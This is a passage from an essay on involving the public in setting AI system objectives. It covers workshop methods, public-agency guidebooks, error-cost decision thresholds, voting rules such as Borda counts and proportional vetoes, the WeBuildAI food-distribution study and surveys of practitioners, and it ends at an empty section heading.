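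Even well-educated people can understand the same words differently. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues at the University of Southampton held three workshops in 2024 and 2025 on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence (*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, 2026). The first two had eight and six members of the public, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. The researchers could not assume that everyone meant the same thing by "agent" or even "artificial intelligence", so they opened each of these two workshops with a short introduction that gave good and bad examples of current AI and possible future effects. A shared glossary, which participants in Montréal recommended, would also help, especially if participants can add the caseworkers' jargon to it.

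### Sketching roles for the system

After the introduction, the Southampton participants completed a story that began with waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They then built models of agents from Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how each might help or harm the community it was meant for. The two groups made 14 models. At a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, research and charities judged whether the agents would work, what they would require, and when between 2025 and 2035 they might be ready.

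The models gave people with no technical training something concrete to show experts. But each workshop had new participants, so the people who made the models were not there to explain or defend them. Schneiders and colleagues suggest involving the same people throughout. The workshops explored what people imagined agents could do in general, so turning those ideas into an objective for a particular system would take further work.

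A team with a specific proposal can start by comparing ways to divide the work between people and AI. Emmanouilidis and colleagues distinguish four broad arrangements. In a welfare office, for example, the first would be a caseworker checking an application without AI. In the second, a program could point out missing documents or recommend an investigation, and the caseworker would decide. In the third, the program could open investigations itself, with or without giving the caseworker a chance to stop them. In the fourth, the caseworker and the program could work through possible explanations for a discrepancy together, and the caseworker would choose one. Participants can act out the same invented application under each arrangement, including the one without AI so that it remains an option.

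### Harms and limits

A project in Los Angeles County shows how much people can contribute before a model exists. After the fires of January 2025, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, proposed a phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs and other data. Without training a model, they showed residents eight mock-up screens with an invented risk score of 72 out of 100, the reasons for it, its margin of uncertainty and ways to reduce the risk.

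Seven residents joined a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025, another 23 watched a recording, and all 30 completed a survey. The town hall alternated short presentations with survey questions and four discussions of about eight minutes each. In one discussion, residents looked at cards showing different properties, such as an overgrown yard close to other houses, and considered what else affected fire risk. Residents named wind, eucalyptus trees, vacant lots, neighbours who neglected their land, and fires started by people, most of which would not show in a photograph of one house.

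Two-thirds of the 30 residents said they were likely to use the app. Of the 28 who answered a question about concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security, and one resident worried that the company would sell the information to insurers. Others thought the app might help them keep their insurance. The researchers put such findings into an "AI Value Map" with nine rows, each linking what residents had said to a design requirement and to what could happen if the team ignored it. To address the concern about insurers, they required the app to stay independent of insurance companies by default and to let residents export their own records. Residents can use a map like this to check whether a comment changed the design.

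Hosseini and colleagues consulted residents before building the model but after setting its objective. They asked residents about their experience of fire, their reactions to the proposal, missing risk factors and useful features, but not whether they wanted an app. Nineteen of the 29 who answered a question about obstacles said that cost might stop them from acting on the app's advice, which suggests that a meeting on remedies without AI could have compared the app with grants for clearing vegetation. The researchers wrote the design requirements themselves. Nobody in the sample lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, two of the communities the fires hit hardest. The researchers present the results as exploratory and plan to involve those communities next.

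Other questions can draw out harms that a discussion of features would miss. Participants can imagine that the system works perfectly and ask what problems that would cause elsewhere. They can also look for assumptions about what people can do. Lockwood gives the example of a tool for preventing domestic abuse whose designers assume that everyone can safely go to the police or a shelter. Survivors would know that some people cannot, and that the tool's advice could put those people in danger.

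Teams often score each harm by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. In HumAIne's manufacturing case, nausea from long use of extended-reality headsets scored 63 (9 × 7) and low customer trust scored 21 (3 × 7). This method ranks harms quickly but can rank rare disasters too low. For example, a false accusation of fraud that makes a family lose its home might have a severity of 9 and a likelihood of 2. It would score 18, below low customer trust. It is safer to discuss every severe harm, whatever its score. Participants should also write down uses they want to forbid, such as sharing welfare scores with the police.

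### Reaching a decision with the Situate AI Guidebook

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) gives US public agencies a set of questions and a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a proposed AI tool. The researchers created it because most toolkits for responsible AI assume that an organisation has already decided to build. One analyst told them about managers who wanted a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The analyst thought the managers saw the idea as a "cool thing we could do", and that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate.

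The researchers developed the guidebook between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people from four public agencies and three community advocacy groups. The participants were seven agency leaders; seven developers, analysts or researchers; seven frontline workers (including social work students with field experience); and 11 community advocates. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, each person or small group chose a situation, such as deciding whether to develop a particular algorithm, and proposed questions that an agency should discuss. A researcher recorded the questions on a shared online board. Between sessions, the researchers merged and sorted them, and they asked later participants to comment on the draft list and procedure.

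The result was 132 questions in four groups:

| Group | Questions | People who should attend, at a minimum | Example, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | Agency leaders, AI practitioners, frontline workers, community members | What evidence shows that the problem exists, and that technology could remedy it? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | AI practitioners, frontline workers, community members, legal experts | Can the people affected take legal action? |
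| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | AI practitioners | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Agency leaders, AI practitioners, frontline workers | Who will monitor the tool, and how does that team fall short of the ideal one? |

The third group needs more people than its minimum because a meeting about data can change the objective. CarCorp, for example, changed its prediction target for lack of data. Several questions on the list concern the evidence for a technological remedy, but the list doesn't include drawing up alternatives without AI.

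An agency begins by appointing a facilitator, who chooses the topics and invites people. The guidebook has 132 questions, too many for one meeting, so it marks one or two in each subsection as recommended. Nineteen of the recommended questions are about goals and intended use, which allows less than five minutes for each in a 90-minute meeting. A facilitator would do better to let participants choose six or seven in advance. During the discussion, the facilitator records disagreements and questions the group cannot yet answer, and plans when to return to them.

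The facilitator then writes a report with four parts: the recommendation, the main reasons for it, any tasks needed to support it fully, and the strongest counter-arguments with a response to each. The group may have to meet again once someone has done the tasks. Kawakami and colleagues originally required everyone to agree on the recommendation, but dropped this after participants called it impractical and unnecessary. Finally, the agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum for anonymous comments.

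The counter-arguments are the most useful part of the report for anyone who later has to judge the decision. A report on Smart Check would have had to include the Participation Council's objection to scoring applicants at all and the city's answer to it. "Proceed if the bias test is satisfactory" would not have answered the objection, which did not depend on the test.

Frontline workers disagreed about how to take part. One thought attendance should be compulsory, because busy staff would otherwise stay away and those who came might not be typical. The same worker said many social workers avoid confrontation and might prefer to meet among themselves first, then bring a written position to the larger meeting. An organiser can make attendance compulsory and also let workers meet first, and can offer applicants the same chance to prepare.

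The guidebook names community members among the people who should discuss goals, but its procedure is for staff. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that the current version is not designed to support conversations between an agency and the public, and that it still needs testing in real use. On the project's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), they call version 1 a work in progress.

### The Data & Society toolkit

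The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, published in May 2026, supplies much of what the guidebook lacks for meetings with the public. Data & Society, a research institute, made it with the GovAI Coalition after 18 months of trials. It is mainly for city staff and includes editable slides, scripts, consent forms and report templates.

Staff hold two sessions with each community group. The first is a 90-minute interactive lecture on AI, with slides and a script in English and Spanish. In the second, staff present the proposed system for at least ten minutes and then spend an hour discussing residents' hopes, expectations and concerns. Staff then use a template to analyse what they heard and write a report, which they ideally publish and share with the people who took part. For a complex project, they can repeat the second session as the system changes.

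The guidebook suits meetings where colleagues question a proposal and commit to a recommendation, while the toolkit suits meetings where they explain the proposal to residents and listen to the response. The toolkit leaves more room for other solutions, since one of its stated aims is to direct attention to remedies the community has identified. It does not measure how large a system's effects would be.

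Staff can use the toolkit at six points, from formulating the problem to responding to a crisis after launch, though Data & Society advises starting as early as possible. An agency that says it used the toolkit may therefore have asked residents about a two-page proposal or a system that was already causing complaints. Someone assessing the agency should ask for the date of the first session and compare it with the date the agency chose what to predict.

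A city could combine the two by holding the toolkit's sessions with applicants while the problem statement is still a draft. Applicants and caseworkers could work through selected guidebook questions together and then write the four-part report. Applicants would need to be present for that final step, because otherwise staff alone would decide which of the applicants' concerns counted as reasons.

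### How facilitators' examples steer participants

A facilitator can influence the outcome without meaning to. Schneiders and colleagues admit that, as computer scientists deciding what to tell people about AI, they were not objective and could have nudged participants. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) describes a similar problem in a workshop on rehabilitation technology. The organisers had introduced co-creation in wholly positive terms, and suspect that this encouraged participants to rate the activities highly. Good ratings at the end of a session are therefore weak evidence that people felt free to object.

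*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019) summarises experiments in which people who saw an example produced solutions very like it, a tendency called *design fixation*. Common examples caused more fixation than unusual ones. But designers who saw good examples also did better work than those who saw flawed ones or none, so it is better to show several different examples, including one without AI, than to show none.

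Images can shape what a group discusses, even when participants can change them. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026) studied 31 people who met in eight groups at a Japanese science museum to imagine future cities and uses for digital signs. Each group started from an AI-generated image that already contained such signs. As the participants talked, a facilitator turned their ideas into instructions for a new image, two to four times in a half-hour activity. The groups developed the look and layout of their cities, but paid less sustained attention to what the technology was for, when people would use it and what infrastructure it required. Some concerns dropped out of the conversation without anyone rejecting them, and the groups did not always notice.

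That is a serious risk in a session about objectives, because a purpose is harder to draw than a screen. It is also hard to tell whose idea an AI-generated image represents. A practitioner in *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects* (2024), a study of image generators in the design of public spaces, worried about not knowing whether "the AI is driving too much". *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) cautions against treating designs made with generative AI as direct evidence of what participants want, because the designs also reflect the model's tendencies and people's reactions to its output. A team that uses such images should introduce them only after participants have described the purpose in their own words, and should keep the prompts.

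The simplest protection is to collect people's ideas before showing them anyone else's. Kawakami and colleagues asked participants for their own questions before showing them the existing list. Five minutes of silent writing at the start of each session has a similar effect and helps people who find it hard to interrupt.

In two studies of training for software designers, *Debiasing architectural decision-making* (2022) and *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), the designers had to produce several options and name at least one drawback of a solution. In the earlier study, one member of each team also watched for people dismissing new information without good reason. In a public meeting, the facilitator should be the first to name a drawback of the city's proposal, because applicants may hesitate to criticise it.

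Kubota and colleagues recommend tracing how topics change from one image to the next and helping groups return to concerns they have lost track of. A list of concerns on the wall is enough for this. Beside each concern, the group writes "adopted", "rejected" with a reason, or "open". The facilitator reads out the open concerns before every break, and any still open at the end go into the report as unanswered.

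## Turning shared aims into measurable targets and settling disagreement

People can agree on an aim such as "help struggling families sooner" because it is vague. They may stop agreeing when developers have to express it in quantities that a program can calculate. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a project on distributing donated food, notes that even people who fully share a moral principle tend to disagree about the metrics, thresholds and trade-offs that put it into practice.

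The following example, in which the city and figures are invented, shows where such disagreements arise. A city has a small team that visits households in difficulty and helps them with debts, heating bills and benefit claims. The team now visits only when someone asks, and the city wants a tool that would estimate which other households need a visit. Ten people, including tenants, visiting staff and housing officers, compared the tool with other remedies and recommended going ahead. They agreed that it should help the team reach families in trouble before they lose their home or their heating.

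### From an aim to a threshold

| Translation | In the household tool | How participants can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Target: what the model estimates | The probability that a household will get an eviction notice or have its energy cut off within six months | Compare the households it would count with those they would want the team to visit |
| Measure: how the city judges success | The share of households in need that the team reaches, and the number of needless visits | Ask how the figures could improve while families were no better off |
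| Constraint: what the tool must never do | Fraud investigators never see the scores, and families can refuse a visit without penalty | Look for ways around it, and ask who would notice a breach |
| Threshold: the probability at which the team visits | 0.10 or 0.25, depending on how bad each kind of error is | See which households gain or lose a visit when it changes |

To check the target, participants can use cards that each describe an invented household. They mark the households they would want the team to visit, and the developers mark those the target would count. The group then discusses the cards that only one side marked. One card might describe a family that moved in with relatives because it could not pay the rent. The target would miss this family because it never got an eviction notice. Another might describe a tenant with a prepayment meter who sits in the cold whenever the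 credit runs out. The supplier never cut this tenant off, so its records show nothing wrong, much as the US health software missed illness where spending was low. The developers could also count meters that stay without credit for two days, if the supplier will share that information.

The measure is harder to check because the city learns about need mainly from the households it visits. If the team visits 100 households and finds 80 in need, the tool looks successful, but nobody knows how many households in need it missed. The city could estimate that number by also visiting a small random sample of households below the threshold. Participants might also point out that staff could raise the number of visits by cutting each one to ten minutes.

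When participants ask for privacy to be protected, developers can either weigh it against accuracy, giving up some privacy for a large enough gain, or ban certain uses altogether. Participants should say whether they want a ban, since only a ban is a constraint.

After each translation of a shared aim into a measurable target, a developer can read the target back in ordinary words, such as "The tool will look for families that are likely to get an eviction notice or lose their energy supply." Anyone who thought the group had agreed on something else can then object before the team trains a model.

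### The cost of each kind of error

Even with a good target, someone has to decide how high the probability must be to justify a visit. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) quotes a criticism from a 2018 study of bail decisions that machine-learning work typically focuses on getting from data to a prediction and neglects the step from prediction to decision.

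Let c_FP be the cost of a needless visit (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of missing a household in need (a false negative). These costs can include fear and hardship as well as money, and each is the extra harm compared with a correct decision. If a household has a probability p of being in need, a visit is needless with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of visiting is therefore (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of staying away is p × c_FN. Visiting is the better choice when

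(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the team should visit when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad missing a household is relative to making a needless visit. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, and if it is three times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

The same rule appears in medicine and cybersecurity. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for allocating donated kidneys. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) sets the threshold at 1/6 where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1/11 for intensive care, where it treats a missed death as ten times as bad as an unnecessary escalation of care. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the rule to cybersecurity alerts in place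 of the usual threshold of 0.5, which is right only when both errors are equally bad.

Suppose the city's tool scores 1,000 households. It gives 100 of them a 0.40 probability of being in need, another 300 a probability of 0.15, and the other 600 a probability of 0.05. If these estimates are accurate, 115 households are in need.

| | Threshold 0.10 (a miss is nine times as bad) | Threshold 0.25 (a miss is three times as bad) |
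|---|---|---|
| Households visited | 400 | 100 |
| Households in need that the team reaches | 85 | 40 |
| Needless visits | 315 | 60 |
| Households in need that the team misses | 30 | 75 |

The choice of threshold affects the 300 households at 0.15. With the lower threshold, the team visits them all and reaches 45 more families in need, but makes 255 more needless visits, or between five and six for each extra family. Someone who would accept up to nine would choose the lower threshold, and someone who would accept only three would choose the higher one.

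Most people can't put a number on the harm of missing a household in need, but they can say how many needless visits they would accept to reach one more. Their answer is the ratio used in the formula. Before anyone gives a number, the group should discuss what each error does to people, since a needless visit may frighten a tenant as well as waste an hour of staff time. If staff phoned first, a needless visit would do less harm, which would justify a lower threshold and more visits.

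The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the data leave out empty prepayment meters, the tool may assign a tenant a probability of 0.05 when the true figure is 0.30, and that tenant will not get a visit under either threshold.

The rule also doesn't account for how many visits the team can make. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts thresholds based on how serious each kind of error is, which stay the same whatever the capacity, with thresholds set to match capacity. If the city's team can make only 150 visits, a threshold of 0.10 leaves 250 qualifying households without a visit. The city must then choose 50 of the 300 households at 0.15, perhaps by drawing lots. Participants can also use the figure of 250 to argue for more staff.

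### Combining different numbers

Suppose the ten participants discuss the question in pairs, and the five pairs would accept 2, 3, 9, 10 and 100 needless visits. If the developers average these answers, they get 24.8, which gives a threshold of about 0.04, and the team visits all 1,000 households. If they instead convert each answer to a threshold and average the thresholds, they get about 0.16, and the team visits only 100. The number of visits therefore depends on a technical choice that nobody discussed.

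The median, or middle answer, avoids this problem. It is 9, so the threshold is 0.10 whichever way the developers calculate it. The pair that said 100 could not have moved the median by saying 1,000. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests median-based procedures for setting numerical thresholds because they limit the influence of outliers and of people who exaggerate to get their way.

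Bachmann and colleagues also want stakeholders to agree, before development begins, on the results a system must achieve to be used. The household group might require the tool to find at least half of the families in need during a trial. To choose which measures to set requirements for, they suggest a vote that selects several at once, so that each affected group can have a measure it cares about. They know of no method for choosing the measures and their minimum values together. The group may have to meet again after the trial if it is still unclear whether the tool has met a requirement.

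### How the voting rule can change the winner

A median works for numbers, but the participants also have to choose a target, and targets have no middle. Suppose they had three to choose from:

- A: the household will fall behind with its rent.
- B: the household will get an eviction notice or have its energy cut off.
- C: the household is entitled to a benefit it has not claimed.

Four people rank them A, B, C. Three rank them C, B, A, and three rank them B, C, A.

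If only first choices count, A wins with four votes, against three each for B and C, even though six of the ten people like A least. The *Borda rule* uses the whole ranking. With three options, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

| Target | From the four who rank A, B, C | From the three who rank C, B, A | From the three who rank B, C, A | Total |
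|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

B wins comfortably and would also beat either rival in a two-way vote. Even C could win if the group instead dropped the option with the fewest first choices and voted again. B and C tie for the fewest, and if a random draw eliminated B, C would beat A by six votes to four.

The Borda rule has a weakness too, because whoever writes the list of options can influence the result. Suppose a housing officer adds two close variants of A, such as arrears within three months and arrears within a year, and everyone ranks them just below A. With five options, a first choice is worth four points and a last choice none. A now gets 28 points and B gets 25, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. The group should agree on the list and the voting rule before anyone ranks the options, and the organiser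 should publish the rankings along with the winner.

### WeBuildAI: models that vote

Lee and colleagues used the Borda rule to settle every decision an algorithm made, with a model voting on behalf of each participant. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. The food was unevenly distributed, with 20% of the recipient organisations receiving 70% of it. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff were unsure how to balance the two.

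The study took a year and began with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six people from donor organisations. The researchers paid them $10 an hour. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. The process, as *WeBuildAI* describes it, had six steps:

1. The researchers drew up eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area served, and the time since an organisation's last donation.
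2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented organisations and chose which should get a donation. A machine-learning program used these answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor.
3. Participants who wanted to go further wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned model.
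4. The researchers showed participants both models, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where they disagreed. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combined the rankings.
6. A dispatcher saw the top 12 organisations, with an explanation of their scores, and made the final choice.

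The researchers ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| | Dispatchers | Combined algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations that went to the half of organisations receiving least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 means equal shares, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
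| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing organisations at random produced a still lower Gini index of 32, so the more even distribution does not show that the participants' judgements helped. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that they did, because random choice did not produce it. These results come from a simulation with past data, which cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the drives or dispatchers would have followed the recommendations.

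The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and all but one thought this should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. One staff member's model therefore counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's. The people who ate the food had no vote, because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service operated. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

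The models were also useful for discussion. Staff found that they disagreed about whether larger or mid-sized organisations should come first. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave as much weight to need. Participants generally came to trust the algorithm and the organisation more, but one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

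A model can also keep voting after its owner has changed their mind. Delgado and colleagues describe a project of this kind in which the model would vote for an unspecified time. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and revising the collective result as people's views change is a basic part of its design. A city that used voting models could require each one to stop voting after a set date until its owner has reviewed it.

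### What a ranking leaves out

Participants in WeBuildAI could say how an algorithm should distribute food, but the exercise gave them no way to ask for something else, such as money for food pantries to buy their own food. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, raise this objection to collecting preferences in general. They studied San Francisco, where families rank public schools and an algorithm assigns places to satisfy the rankings as far as possible. The school district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for fairer access and more diverse classrooms, but voted to redesign it in 2018 after widespread complaints.

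Robertson and Salehi dispute three assumptions behind such systems. The first is that people already have fixed preferences, but parents choosing among 72 elementary schools found the research slow and frustrating, and relied on what other parents told them. The second is that a ranking captures everything a family needs. A parent without a car could not seriously consider a school with no bus route. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children would not have to leave them, but parents could not express that demand by ranking existing schools. The third is that satisfying individual preferences is best for everyone together. The schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

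The objection is weaker against WeBuildAI, whose participants chose rules for a whole service rather than places for their own children. Robertson and Salehi accept that combining preferences can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources. But the household group can't tell from its Borda count whether anyone wants B, because all ten people might prefer having no tool to any of the three targets. The ballot should include "no tool" and a blank line for other ideas, and ask people to mark every option they could accept.

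How organisers ask also affects the answers. In WeBuildAI, one staff member focused on travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote scoring rules. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends accepting partial or uncertain answers from people who have not made up their minds.

People also don't always give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) repeatedly asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) ran a larger study, following 404 people over three to five sessions. Answers changed 6–20% of the time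 on average, most often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Some people came to rely on fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random.

Such changes make it unclear which answer a system should follow. If someone has reconsidered, the later answer deserves more weight, but if they were tired, neither answer may be reliable. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) points out that systems trained on people's moral judgements depend on collecting those judgements accurately. In the household project, the organiser could repeat a few questions a week later and ask anyone who changed their answer why. If many people waver between 3 and 9 needless visits, reporting the median as exactly 9 would give a false impression of certainty.

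### Deliberation

*Deliberation* means exchanging reasons and evidence before deciding. Delgado and colleagues explain that the theory of deliberation emerged partly in response to methods that only add up preferences. They also report that critics use the term "pseudo-participation" for processes in which people only choose among options that others have set.

In the household group, the four people who prefer A might explain that the city has reliable records of rent arrears but no data from energy suppliers. If a supplier then agreed to share its data, some of them might switch to B. Someone might also suggest sending a letter that offers a visit, which would reduce the harm of a false alarm. A vote on A, B and C would not have brought out the reason for preferring A or the idea of sending a letter.

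But discussion favours people who are already confident. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) notes that critics have long observed that real deliberation inherits society's inequalities of power, status and information. It also cites work suggesting that including varied viewpoints helps less as problems grow larger and more complex. A housing officer may know the regulations by heart, and a tenant may depend on that officer for repairs, but a secret ballot gives them equal votes.

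The group can use both methods by ranking the options privately, discussing them, and ranking them privately again. The organiser reports both results and the reasons people gave for changing their rankings. If only the tenants changed their rankings, and all of them moved towards the officers' choice, the organiser should find out whether they were persuaded or intimidated. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) offers questions for judging a discussion, including whether people justify their claims, whether positions change, and whether participants recognise the remaining disagreements as legitimate.

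Some disagreements will remain because people's values conflict. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) found that few papers on participatory machine learning dealt with such cases. Software can help a group look for common ground, and developers use related methods to gather public views on how language models should behave. The Habermas machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn people's written opinions into possible group statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains how it selects one. The language model writes 16 statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system repeats this for four rounds, keeping the predicted winner of each, and the people then rank the four winners themselves.

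Tessler and colleagues found that groups that used the machine moved towards a common position and that, on average, minority opinions influenced the winning statement. Chooi and colleagues object that this does not guarantee any particular minority an influence, because the machine's voting rule lets even a slight majority override everyone else.

### Vetoes and rights

Chooi and colleagues propose protecting minorities with a *proportional veto*, which Moulin developed in 1981. The larger a group is, the more easily it can block an option. A group with 30% of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to that option.

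Six of the ten people in the household group prefer both B and C to A. They are 60% of the voters, so to block A they need to prefer more than 40% of the options to it. They prefer two-thirds, so they can block A. The four who like C least are 40% of the voters, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the options to C. They also prefer two-thirds, so they can block C. No group can block B, so it is the only target left.

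Three people could not have blocked an option, because they would have needed to prefer more than 70% of the options to it, and with three options the most they can prefer is two-thirds. With only two options, blocking one would take a majority. A short list can therefore leave a minority without a veto, which is another reason to let participants add options.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should consent to. Each person ranks the options and marks those they find acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or because a clearly better option exists. People cannot help block an option they marked as acceptable, so if the four who like C least had marked it as acceptable, their veto would no longer apply. The result is a shortlist, possibly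 empty, from which someone chooses later. When a minority blocks an option, the organiser must be able to identify that group and ask its members what would change their minds.

Even a proportional veto does little to protect one person. If nine of the ten participants wanted fraud investigators to see the scores, the tenth could block it only by preferring more than 90% of the options to that one. A right protects people however few they are, so the ban on sharing scores belongs among the constraints, which no vote on the target or threshold can remove. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach as one remedy for socially unacceptable opinions among participants, limiting participants' control by principles that everyone can accept. Some rights come from the law, and the group can ask the city to add others.

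Vetoes also have a downside, because blocking every proposal leaves the present arrangement in place. In the invented city, the team would keep visiting only people who ask, and families who don't know about the team would get no help. Amsterdam was likewise left with its old process when it dropped Smart Check. The present arrangement should therefore be on the list, open to the same objections as the new proposals.

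Each method suits different decisions about the household tool:

| Decision | Method |
|---|---|
| Whether to have a tool, and which targets to consider | Discussion, with "no tool" and present practice on the list |
| Which target to use | Private rankings before and after discussion, with a proportional veto |
| How many needless visits to accept for each extra family | The median of private answers, after discussing the harm of each error |
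| Who may see the scores, and whether families can refuse a visit | Rights, which no vote can remove |

The group should also decide in advance what happens if every option is ruled out. For example, the team could keep visiting people who ask while advertising the service more widely, and the group could give itself three months to draw up a new list.

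## What prevents joint objective-setting in commercial projects

The tenants and staff in the invented city could reject all three targets because the city had asked them which one to use. Companies that build AI systems rarely ask such a question. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) provides the most complete evidence, comparing published advice on involving stakeholders with what people who build AI report doing.

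### What practitioners reported

The researchers began with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. They excluded guidance by companies so that they could compare outside expectations with commercial practice. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision power towards the people a system affects, and 26 recommended it to understand the setting in which the system would work. Fewer gave anticipating risks (22), public understanding and trust (16) or public scrutiny (15) as reasons.

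Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 practitioners. Most questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, so that people would report what they had done rather than what they approved of. The respondents' most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), to make the system easier to use (48%) and to meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected, and those who chose this reason ranked it low.

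| Group | Respondents who expected their system to affect it | Respondents who involved it | Share who involved it among those who expected an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 75% | 58% | 62% |
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% | 14% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% | 8% |

Of the 42 respondents who expected their system to affect non-users, six involved any non-users. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant link between expecting to affect a group and involving it, though with so few cases their test could easily have missed one. Eight respondents said they had involved affected non-users even though they did not expect their system to affect any, so some respondents probably understood the categories differently.

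When asked who set the scope of involvement, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% named a user experience (UX) researcher, who studies how people use a product. Outsiders mostly encountered the system as a prototype (42%) or in usability tests (41%). They could still improve the interface at that stage, but the system's purpose was normally settled.

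The researchers also interviewed ten of the respondents. None described identifying a system's objective jointly with its intended users or with affected non-users. In nearly every case, the company's management or a customer's management had given interviewees the objective, often in a way they found unclear. Three interviewees had asked outsiders afterwards whether the objective was worth pursuing.

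These results come from a narrow sample. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some 84% of respondents lived in Europe, 82% were men, and 78% had worked on AI for three years or less. A junior developer may not know whom management consulted before the project started. Nine of the ten interviewees were men, six lived in the United Kingdom, and one worked in the public sector. However, the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who favoured it. Kallina and colleagues expect a less interested group to report even less involvement.

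### Research projects have the same gap

Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because joint objective-setting is also rare in research. Delgado and colleagues selected 80 research papers that described a participatory approach, yet only eight projects let stakeholders help shape the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI, since the researchers had already defined every project as an AI project. Stakeholders could influence the user interface in all 80, but only eight projects gave them a say in the kind of model, its inputs, what it optimised or the threshold for acting. Project leaders picked the participants in 74. Of the 68 projects that used surveys, interviews or similar methods to learn what people wanted, 57 did so only once.

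The difference between eight in 80 and none in ten does not show that companies do worse. If one commercial project in ten set its objective jointly, a researcher who interviewed people from ten projects would still find none that did so about 35% of the time.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who wrote these papers, seven of them at universities. Academics had to publish quickly, find money for their students and fit projects into a semester. One had started a multi-year project hoping that outside funding would follow. If it does not, the researchers may have to abandon the people they recruited. Grant applications and company budget requests have much the same effect, because each usually describes an AI system before the applicant has the money to invite anyone to discuss it.

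### AI labs in 2022, and the evidence since

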